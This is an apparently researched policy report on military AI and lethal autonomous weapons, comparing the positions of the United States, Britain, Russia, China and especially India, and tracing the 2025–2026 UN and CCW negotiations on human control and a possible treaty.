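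Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that used Claude to choose its own targets would normally need testing and two rounds of senior approval. The Pentagon wants its own officials to judge when a model is reliable enough, while Anthropic wanted to withhold its product until it was satisfied too. The courts are not deciding whether a language model is fit to run a weapon. A commander has good reason to want software that won't refuse during an operation, but a company that knows its model's weaknesses can reasonably decline to sell it for a job it expects the model to do badly.

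### Britain's debate

The British officials in Semafor's report are considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose the targets. The report does not identify those requirements, and Britain's published policy is looser. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this might mean that a person supervises the system in real time, or that people control it through the limits they set. The second option resembles the American approach, since human involvement may end before the weapon finds a target.

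Lifting a strict requirement might therefore mean changing internal rules that go further than the 2022 policy. It might also mean abandoning the ministry's statement in that policy that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This would be the bigger change, because it would allow Britain to buy drones that search for targets after losing the link to their operators. Britain has not proposed new international law to accompany either change, and has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

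Semafor also reports doubts among people who would use such weapons. A senior American special operations officer warned that troops must make sure AI uses force only against the targets they intend.

### Russia

In working papers for the Geneva experts, Russia describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned system, *other than ordnance*, that carries out missions without any involvement by an operator. A drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably ordnance, so even if investigators are right that the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target, Russia could say that it was not an autonomous weapon.

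In the Russian papers, the official who sets the mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for the result. That official can keep control by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, or by keeping a way to intervene and switch the weapon off. Russia holds that each state should choose its own form of control, and that direct control by an operator is only one option.

Russia sees no need for a new treaty or a moratorium. A 2019 paper argues that automation can make weapons more accurate and so reduce accidental strikes on civilians. The American delegation made a similar argument in 2018. But accuracy protects civilians only when the user isn't aiming at them. If investigators are right that people programmed the Zaporizhzhia drone to fly to a civilian gas station, better navigation would only have made that attack more effective.

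### China

China expects machines to play a growing part in war, and its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. In a 2021 position paper, China said that weapons using AI should remain under human control and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

A Chinese working paper of 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time. An unacceptable weapon has five features, which China first listed in 2018:

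1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns by itself, in ways that go beyond what people expect.

China says it would support a treaty against unacceptable weapons when conditions are ripe. If a weapon must have all five features to qualify, as China seems to intend in the paper, the treaty would ban almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Few commanders have a use for a weapon that can't be stopped and attacks regardless of target. In 2018 China also said the ban it favoured would cover using such weapons but not developing them.

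### Where the four states differ

The ten drones that Ukraine reportedly sent to search for targets near Chasiv Yar had cut their radio link, so nobody could call them back. They are a useful test of how each state's published position would apply if its own forces used such a drone.

| State | What it asks of people | A drone that searches alone with no link | New treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Possible after two rounds of senior approval, or with a waiver | Unnecessary |
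| Britain | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Hard to square with the 2022 pledge, though preset limits might count as involvement | Unnecessary |
| Russia | An official sets the mission and orders the attack | Possible, and perhaps not an autonomous weapon | Opposed |
| China | Constant control and the power to suspend | Not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but not clearly unacceptable either | Supported in principle, for a narrow class |

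The United States has published the most detailed procedure of the four, including the names of the offices that must approve a weapon. China's written standard for an acceptable weapon is the strictest, since a drone out of radio contact fails it. But China proposes to ban only the five-feature class, and it has no rule for drones that are neither acceptable nor in that class. None of the four publicly requires a person to approve every attack, so Cooper's promise that humans will always decide what to shoot goes further than any of these policies.

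## How India describes the role of AI in its forces

The Indian Army says that it used AI heavily in Operation Sindoor, India's conflict with Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025, and that it kept a human in the loop throughout. A senior general has since called for human control to become law. But in Geneva, India's diplomats have supported a ban on only a narrow group of weapons, and they have resisted wording that might oblige people to control a weapon while it operates.

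### The tools of Operation Sindoor

Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, described the Army's software to journalists in October 2025. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the Army used about 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and supplies. Sahni said that Indian developers had made the tools and trained them on Army data. Small language models helped collate reports so that officers could review events from the previous three hours.

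| Tool | What it uses | What it gives the user |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS) | Intercepted signals and past records | The type, movements and parent unit of enemy sensors |
| Trinetra, linked to the Army's Project Sanjay | Data from battlefield sensors | One picture of the battlefield for several levels of command |
| Weather app, built with the India Meteorological Department | Weather data | Forecasts reaching deep into enemy territory |
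| Heat maps at the joint control centre | Combined reports | A guide to where resources should go first |

Electronic intelligence of this kind works because each type of radar transmits at particular frequencies and in a particular pattern. Analysts who have recorded those patterns for years can often tell which type of radar sent a new signal, and sometimes which individual set. Suppose one radar has accompanied the same missile regiment on every exercise since 2010. If Indian receivers pick up that radar near a border town, the software can suggest that the regiment is there too, even if nobody has seen its launchers. The method fails if the regiment keeps the radar switched off or lends it to another unit.

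Sahni said the model drew on about 26 years of data. In ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, he claims it was 94% accurate in working out where a gun or missile unit would be.

The weather app matters because a shell fired at a target 30 kilometres away spends more than a minute in the air, and a strong crosswind can push it hundreds of metres off course. Rediff reports that the app forecast conditions 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint reports 48 hours. Either is enough time to plan a strike, though gunners would still want fresh wind readings before firing.

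The statement that humans stayed in the loop is credible for these tools because, as Sahni described them, none could fire a weapon. It is less clear how carefully officers checked the locations before ordering strikes, since neither account of the briefing describes who approved a target or how long they had. The description also comes entirely from the Army, which had an interest in showing that its home-grown software worked.

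In February 2026, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, who heads the command responsible for India's nuclear forces, said that the Army had used predictive AI tools against Chinese attempts to overwhelm Indian positions in the Yangtse sector in December 2022. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, notes that people had previously assumed the warning of the attempts came from the United States. Both accounts could be true, but without a record of what the software predicted and when, outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

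### Systems in service and in development

India set up a task force on military AI in February 2018, and a year later it created a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency. In 2022 the defence minister launched 75 AI products, including autonomous robots and tools for transcribing speech. The Army has developed a "silent sentry", a robot that slides along a rail on the border fence with Pakistan and looks for people.

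*The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) draws on a January interview with Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, who by then held Sahni's former post. Chhibber described two of the Army's newer systems. Ekam AI offers staff a chat program, help with documents and specialised bots on the Army's own secure network. Sama Drishti answers commanders' questions about operations. For example, a brigade commander might ask which nearby units have enough fuel for a night march. The software retrieves only the data the officer is allowed to see and replies with a written assessment or a map.

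Larger predictive programs are less advanced. Chhibber said tools for forecasting supply needs, equipment failures and the outcome of operations were still in development. This is compatible with Sahni's account of Operation Sindoor, because locating radars requires one good archive, while forecasting demand for spare parts requires reliable records from every brigade, many of which the Army is still converting from paper.

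The Army is also building its own language model, Ekam LLM, and plans to run about 100 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) on isolated networks. Sahni had said in October 2025 that a military language model would be fully working in six months. Owning the model keeps the Army's data at home and prevents a foreign supplier from restricting how the Army uses it. Concern about such restrictions is understandable after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but owning a model does not make its answers more accurate.

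Some Indian weapons already use AI for more than advice. In February 2023 the Army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory and home in on moving columns of armour. Joshi does not say whether an operator picks each target, so it is unclear whether the drones meet the experts' characterisation of autonomous weapons.

### Human control "as law"

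At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Army staff, gave the fullest public statement of how Indian officers think AI should be used. He said India must institutionalise human control "not as a slogan but as law", according to The Indian Express' *India must institutionalise human control over AI systems for military use* (2026). The rules would define which functions AI may assist with, where it may recommend an action, and which decisions must always remain human.

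He did not assign particular tasks to these groups, and much depends on how the tasks are divided. For the vehicle beside the warehouse, a weak version of the law might require a person only to give final approval. A stronger version would also require a person to decide whether the vehicle is a launcher, so an officer could not simply accept the software's label before choosing a weapon.

Shinghal also wants the forces to test AI as rigorously as they test weapons. A model trained on clear satellite images in a laboratory may fail on images from a real battlefield, so he wants trials in contested conditions before the forces rely on it. "After all, an AI-enabled system is not a software, it's a weapon," he said. Taken literally, his statement would extend weapons testing to decision-support programs, which America's Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover. He also wants commanders trained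 to question such programs, and he worries that a machine's recommendation could give a commander a "moral buffer" after a wrong decision.

Chhibber's account allows more autonomy. He said that current AI works under full human control, but also that the Army follows both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop principles. He added that "fully autonomous combat roles" were "in progress", which could mean anything from a study to a weapon under development. Bhattacharjya writes that the Army might later let AI make tactical or lethal decisions independently. Sahni's assurance is therefore best read as a description of what the Army did in May 2025, not as a commitment to do the same in the next war.

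### The framework for trustworthy AI

India has a written standard for military AI, though it is not a law. In October 2024 General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of the defence ministry's research organisation, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework and guidelines. The framework sets criteria for trustworthy systems and ties the checks to risk, so a program for finding targets should face harder tests than one for sorting leave requests.

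The framework has five principles. Applied to a model that looks for rocket launchers in drone video, they might raise questions like these:

- *Reliability and robustness*: does the model still recognise a launcher at night, in dust or under netting?
- *Safety and security*: could an enemy tamper with the model, or fool it with a painted decoy?
- *Transparency*: can an analyst find out why the model flagged this vehicle?
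- *Fairness*: does it make more mistakes in some places, or about some groups of people, than others?
- *Privacy*: who can see the personal information in its data?

The first two questions address Shinghal's worry about models that work only in the laboratory. But human control is not among the five principles, so a drone could satisfy all of them and still attack without anyone's approval. The framework can help show whether a system works well, but a separate rule of the kind Shinghal proposed is needed to establish which decisions people must make.

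### The ban India would accept

India's diplomats told the Geneva experts in March 2025 that they supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons that are "fully autonomous and cannot be used in compliance with IHL", or international humanitarian law (*Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS*, 2025). The ban would apply only to weapons that meet both conditions.

The second condition removes most of the ban's effect, because existing law forbids using a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. A new prohibition might still settle arguments about which weapons those are, but India's wording does not name any.

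India defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. It divides an attack into identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and it calls a weapon fully autonomous only if no person is in or on the loop at any of the three stages. It counts a weapon as lethal only if it was designed to kill and is used in a way that kills. India's May 2025 working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, adds that any rules should cover only weapons designed for use against humans, and should exclude both uncrewed vehicles and any weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop.

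These definitions give the following results for some familiar cases.

| Case | Would the rules cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a strike and an officer approves it | No | A human is in the loop |
| Patriot fires automatically while its crew watches | No | A human is on the loop, and the weapon is already in use |
| An unsupervised rocket battery fires at suspected launchers | Doubtful | No person intervenes, but its makers may have designed it to hit vehicles rather than people |
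| Ten drones reportedly hunt soldiers near Chasiv Yar with no link | Unclear | They are fully autonomous, but India excludes uncrewed vehicles |

The last exclusion, for uncrewed vehicles, has a serious drafting problem. Most of the weapons at issue in this debate are uncrewed vehicles, so a literal reading would leave the rules with very little to regulate. India may only mean that the absence of a crew does not by itself make a vehicle an autonomous weapon. In March its delegation spoke of existing drones that have a degree of autonomy but fall below its threshold, but the working paper does not limit the exclusion to vehicles below that threshold.

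India supports rules on the use of lethal autonomous weapons that can be used lawfully, with each state implementing the rules through its own policies. It also favours voluntary safeguards, including fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, testing and training. It asked to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in the section of the experts' draft on reducing risks. It wanted limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation to apply only "where appropriate and feasible".

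India also asked to replace "civilians" in part of the draft with "non-combatants", because civilians sometimes take part in fighting. Under existing law, civilians already lose their protection from attack while they directly participate in hostilities, so armies do not need a new term, and introducing one could create doubt about who is protected.

India wants rules on autonomous weapons to cover how armed forces use them, not the underlying technology or its development. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan, 2025), a brief on the government's thinking from MP-IDSA, a New Delhi defence institute, compares this approach to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which did not ban lasers themselves. The comparison works well for image recognition, which has many civilian uses, but less well for a finished weapon with a built-in mode for choosing its own targets. If the rules covered only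 use, an army could buy thousands of these weapons and leave the mode switched off, but it would be under great pressure to switch it on if it were losing a war.

### Human judgement without human control

In its March statements, India also asked the experts to delete "human control" from the section on using these weapons and keep only "human judgement". It argued that the group had not agreed on a principle of human control, that software can also exercise control, and that judgement is broad enough to include control.

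By September 2025 the chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India (2025) objected that the group had accepted "judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 but never the two together, and that combining them might create undefined obligations. In India's view, the phrase "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation", and people could satisfy it through earlier decisions about the weapon's design and programming and the mission plan. India said it was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase and asked the group to agree on what it meant.

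India is right that the phrase is vague, but "human judgement" alone is no clearer, and it leaves out control, which also matters. A commander who studies good intelligence and sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley has exercised judgement. But if a bus full of refugees then drives into the valley and the drone has no radio link, the commander can no longer control it.

India's reading resembles the American approach. It is looser than the human-in-the-loop practice that Sahni described. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar might well satisfy it if engineers had limited their targets and a commander had chosen the area. Pradhan nevertheless places India among the states that stress "meaningful human control", but notes that it leans towards those that consider existing law sufficient. The request to delete the words suggests that India now fits better in the second group.

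India did not get all the wording it wanted. It had asked for a characterisation that took account of a weapon's design and covered only lethal effects, but the December 2025 draft was not limited to lethal effects and the final version applies regardless of the designers' purpose. The group works by consensus, so India could have blocked the final report but did not.

### Nuclear decisions

India is firmer about nuclear weapons. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (India, 2026). He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control raises questions, and called human judgement and oversight essential in all military uses of AI.

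His promise covers the decision to launch, but not the systems that warn of an attack. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. A leader with only minutes to respond might trust a similar false report and order a launch, in which case a human would have made the decision, as India promises, but based on a machine's mistake.

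In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that goes further, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

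India abstained, evidently more willing to make its own promise than to accept a broader one written by others. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026), written by a former foreign ministry official, attributes the abstention to concern that the text neglected the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India. His interpretation is sympathetic, but it fits India's long-standing objection to nuclear rules that treat states differently.

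### From a vote against to a vote in favour

India has changed its votes on autonomous weapons more than its definitions. It voted against the first resolution on the subject in 2023, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The only other states to vote against it were Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger.

| Date | Subject of the resolution | India's vote |
|---|---|---|
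| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Against |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | In favour |
| November 2025 | AI in the military domain | In favour |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Abstained |
| October 2026 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons | Not among the five against |

In explaining its vote for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, India (2025) said the sponsors had accommodated its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. In the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". India could support that without accepting a treaty, because the CCW decides by consensus and the experts' mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

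India abstained on one paragraph of that resolution because it referred to human rights law. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) shows that the paragraph passed in committee by 140 votes to none, with nine abstentions. India explained its objection more fully in a second 2025 statement, on military AI in general, saying that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, which it regards as governed by humanitarian law. The difference can matter in practice because human rights law generally sets a stricter test for killing someone.

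The October 2026 resolution was more demanding because it called for negotiations on rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states supported it and five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. It does not list the states that abstained, so India may have supported the resolution or abstained.

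India's position at the CCW conference in November 2026 is also known only in outline. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and make recommendations on its legal status. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) blames the United States, Russia and Israel for the failure to commit to binding rules, and does not mention India. Two months earlier, however, the campaign group Lex International had named India among the "key opponents of negotiations", according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

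The outcome suited India because it kept the work in the CCW, preserved every member's veto and postponed the decision on a treaty. India had no obvious reason to fight for weaker terms, especially since larger powers were already doing so. None of this shows how India would vote on a binding text.

### Why India wants room to manoeuvre

Pradhan says India is cautious partly because of its security situation. Pakistan and China are hostile neighbours with nuclear weapons, and China is investing heavily in what it calls intelligentised warfare. Sahni said China had supported Pakistan openly and covertly during Operation Sindoor, and that he expected this to continue. Indian planners therefore have to consider fighting two opponents who share technology.

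Pradhan also lists Pakistan and China among roughly 30 states that have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although China's proposed ban covers only weapons with the five features it specifies. A ban on all three countries might suit India if each could check that the others were complying. Checking would be difficult because an army could enable autonomous attacks by changing one setting after an inspection.

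India's other main concern is access to technology. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. Indian officials fear that rules on autonomy could similarly let the leading states keep their systems while making it hard for others to buy chips or software. In the working paper, India therefore insists that states keep their access to technology for peaceful and developmental uses.

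This is a good argument against export restrictions but a weaker one against banning the use of certain weapons. Such a ban would apply equally to every member, like the chemical and biological weapons treaties India has joined. A more advanced country might still find it easier to build weapons that met the rules, which could leave India at a disadvantage.

India's policy on landmines may be the best guide to what kind of agreement on autonomous weapons it would sign. It has stayed out of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because it considers them a legitimate defence for a country with long borders. But it belongs to the CCW protocol that restricts mines, has stopped producing undetectable ones and has made its existing stock detectable. An agreement that required autonomous weapons to be tested and to deactivate automatically, but let armies keep them, would follow the same pattern.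 Pradhan recommends an even weaker measure, a political declaration that would not be legally binding.

### Officers, diplomats and impatient critics

A national law like the one Shinghal proposed would be consistent with the diplomats' view that each state should regulate these weapons in its own way. But Shinghal wants humans always to make the decisions for some functions, while the delegation in Geneva says that decisions made during design and programming can be enough. He also wants tests in contested conditions. The delegation supported rigorous testing in realistic simulations, but said only that states are "encouraged" to do it.

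Shinghal was also more hopeful about international rules. He said the world would eventually regulate military AI as it had regulated nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and landmines. Since India rejects the main landmine treaty, it is unclear how strict he expects the new rules to be. He was speaking at a summit, and the government has not adopted his proposal as its negotiating position. An opinion article in Hindustan Times goes further and urges India to lead work on a global framework, since India chaired the first meetings of the Geneva experts in 2017.

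Other Indians complain that the forces are adopting AI too slowly. Raj Shukla, a retired lieutenant general, told Bhattacharjya that a Rafale fighter with "fancy missiles" is useless without satellites to find targets and cyber tools to disrupt the enemy's command. He wants India to copy Ukraine, which he says can detect and hit Russian movements within five or six minutes along a front of 600 to 700 kilometres. He offers no evidence of how much of that speed comes from AI rather than from the number of drones.

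Limited funding is part of the problem. In 2022 the government promised each of the three services ₹100 crore (about $12 million) a year for AI. Bhattacharjya cites estimates of $2–3 billion a year for China and $13 billion for the United States. These figures probably don't count the same things, and India has announced more funding since, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in accounting.

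Joshi puts more emphasis on organisation. He blames slow procurement, rivalry between the services and a culture that avoids risk. The Army, Navy and Air Force have not fully integrated their data, so a model trained by one service may lack data that another holds. For instance, an Army program without access to Air Force flight plans might flag a returning Indian drone as hostile. Joshi does not think India can compete with China in every area of AI, and he recommends concentrating on a few capabilities that could deter an attack, with humans ultimately in command. The trials Shinghal wants would further delay purchases Joshi already considers slow, but without them a force might not discover a model's faults until combat.

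## The case for binding limits, and the United Nations talks

India would accept a ban only on weapons that existing law already forbids armies to use. The Red Cross, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments want a treaty that goes further, because they think existing law leaves too much to each army's interpretation.

Their proposed treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and limit, and those that target people. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for instance by type of target, area and duration. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, says the organisation does not want to ban every autonomous weapon, according to a Guardian report relayed in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). A ship's missile defences could stay in service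 under this scheme, but it would prohibit the ten drones that Ukraine reportedly sent to hunt soldiers near Chasiv Yar.

### Why users must be able to predict the effects

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. This is a legal problem because attackers must judge each attack individually. Whether the harm to civilians would be excessive depends on who is nearby at the time, and a commander can't weigh that harm without knowing roughly where the weapon will strike.

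Limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search make its effects easier to predict. Suppose that civilian lorries which the software would mistake for rocket launchers turn up at a rate of one an hour in every 100 square kilometres. A weapon that searches a circle with a radius of one kilometre for ten minutes has about a 1 in 190 chance of encountering such a lorry. A weapon that searches a circle with a radius of ten kilometres for two hours will encounter about six. The software is equally accurate in both cases. But the commander can look over the smaller area beforehand and accept a small, known risk, whereas before the longer search the commander can't tell which lorries the weapon might attack or who will be near them.

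Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the long search may be unlawful today, as supporters of that law can argue. But the general rule does not specify how large an area is too large, and armies may answer differently. Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC's proposed wording contains no figures for area or time either. Its more useful additions rule out whole groups of targets.

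### Tanks, buses and people

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two such additions. One would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, use or intended use. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus may look the same to a sensor in both cases, whereas a tank is always a military object.

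This rule would prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. A bakery's warehouse full of rockets and a bridge that enemy convoys use may both be lawful targets, but neither is military by nature. A commander who wanted to destroy one would need a weapon that a person aims.

The other addition would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose *target profile*, the set of characteristics the weapon is set to detect, represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them.

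Enemy soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A medic may see at once that a man on the ground is no longer a threat, but a drone that recognises uniforms and body heat may not. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. One danger it mentions is violating the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

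The ICRC also worries about such weapons spreading to police forces. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which they must judge from what the suspect is doing and what else might work. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could also obtain the weapons. A treaty would not bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories and stockpiles that might supply them.

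The ICRC draws its line according to what a weapon targets rather than who dies, so an opponent might ask why a machine may destroy a tank with three people inside but not shoot the soldier standing next to it. The legal argument supports this distinction fairly well, since it is much easier to establish that a tank is a lawful target than that a person is. The moral argument supports it less well, because no human chose to kill the tank's crew either.

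### The moral argument

The legal objection would weaken if software became better than frightened soldiers at recognising surrender, but the moral objection would remain. Droege calls the targeting of human beings by machines a moral line that nobody may cross, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the ICRC's demand that states never leave life-and-death decisions to machines. On this view, someone should first decide that a particular person, or at least the people in a particular place, may be killed. When a drone searches a district and matches a shape to a profile, nobody has made that decision about the person who dies.

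People who fire ordinary weapons don't give their victims much individual attention either. A gunner who shells a trench may never see the soldiers in it. Defenders of the moral argument can answer that the gunner knows which trench it is and can stop if a white flag goes up. That distinguishes artillery from a drone that searches for targets for two hours, but less clearly from one that attacks whoever is in a single trench during the next minute.

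A harder objection to a ban is the American argument that autonomy can spare civilians. If autonomous weapons reliably killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Some people would accept those deaths on principle, as they accept a ban on torture even where torture might save someone, and others would not. Governments do not yet face that choice, because there is no good public evidence that autonomous weapons targeting people spare civilians.

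### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on its elements of an instrument. The elements are not a treaty and bind nobody. A July 2026 draft already contained most of their structure, but delegations weakened or removed parts of it during the final week. The following table uses the July draft's paragraph numbers because later deletions changed the numbering.

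| Subject | Drafts of July and early September | Result of the final week |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use (31–34) | No use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires; no manufacture of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Prohibitions on use remain; the one on manufacture does not |
| Human judgement and control (36) | A requirement with four practical measures | The requirement remains, with less practical guidance |
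| Testing (38–39) | Tests in realistic and varied conditions; predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects; the details of testing are still open |
| Responsibility | People remain accountable; weapons operate within a human chain of command | General measures remain; how to apply them is still open |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains why he deleted paragraph 34 from the July draft. Chile's delegate described the paragraph as a ban on manufacturing weapons that nobody could use lawfully, according to the United Nations transcript of the next session. The chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states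 already have, so he left the subject for possible negotiations. Chile regretted the deletion, as did Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines. The experts' draft of December 2025 had included a limit to military objectives by nature, but the July text had neither that limit nor a ban on targeting people.

The group agreed that users need to exercise human judgement and control to comply with the law, but not that a person must approve or watch each attack. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record on the last afternoon that the wording does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. A commander who sets the limits for an automated rocket battery and then leaves it to fire could probably meet that standard.

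The order of the words may matter too. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgement and control". After the agreement, the chair and the American delegate said "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. This would suit India, which had argued that software can also exercise control. France, however, still understood the text to mean that humans control these weapons.

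The July draft listed four qualities for weapons. A weapon is predictable if it behaves as expected in known conditions, and reliable if it keeps doing so. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if someone can tell why it did it. Explainability is the hardest of these for a learned image model. Its logs may record that it identified a lorry as a target with a score of 0.93, but not that a shadow caused the mistake. Chile complained that the September draft no longer gave explainability the same weight as the other three. The chair had also softened the duty to ensure that people understand a weapon to a duty to ensure that they *can* understand it, because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

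France listed several subjects the experts still had to work on. The December draft had covered two of them, legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. An army that retrains its drones between missions therefore can't tell from the agreed elements whether each new version needs another review.

Peru's delegate said the September draft made clear that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control, which requires users to understand how the weapon works. The experts agreed on general measures, but France noted that they had not agreed on how to put accountability into practice.

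Turkey also said that "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has. If other governments read it the same way, the elements mainly restate existing law. They also give states an agreed description of the weapons, which states had failed to reach for years. The ICRC had called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiations, despite its gaps, because it expected negotiators to add the missing prohibitions, and after the final week they have more of them to add.

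### Votes in New York

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and no single state can block a resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions cannot oblige the CCW to act. The following totals come from the Assembly's First Committee.

| Year | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
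| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the experts' elements with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Support stayed roughly level while the requests became more demanding. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026.

Voting for a resolution is easy for a government, so other counts may be more revealing. In September 2025, 42 states jointly said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By the following August more than 70 had said so, including 66 of the CCW's members, just over half (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure for the middle of the November review conference, but a state can support a binding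 instrument without accepting this draft as its basis. All three counts come from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

### Rival timetables

Before the conference, governments and campaigners disagreed about how long the next stage should take and what it should produce.

| Who | Proposed next step | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | One year of negotiations | A binding protocol |
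| Peru | Two years of work | A protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Start without settling the form | Open |
| United States | Five years of work | A non-binding text |
| Russia | More discussion among experts | No new restrictions |

The campaigners set out their one-year plan in a statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before the conference. They argued that armed forces were already testing and deploying such weapons and that some states had used the consensus rule to block progress. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

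At the September meeting, France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Britain also wanted an approach with broad support. Switzerland preferred a binding instrument but was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments. This flexibility made an agreement more likely, but it also gave opponents of a treaty a reason to hold out for weaker terms.

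The American delegation argued that more detailed rules would need more time, more meetings each year and subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. It also wanted states to exchange information voluntarily about how they apply the law to these weapons. The gaps that France listed support the request for detailed work. But a process that began in 2026 would end in 2031 with a non-binding text, and five years is a long time in a field where jamming can make a drone's navigation system obsolete in three months.

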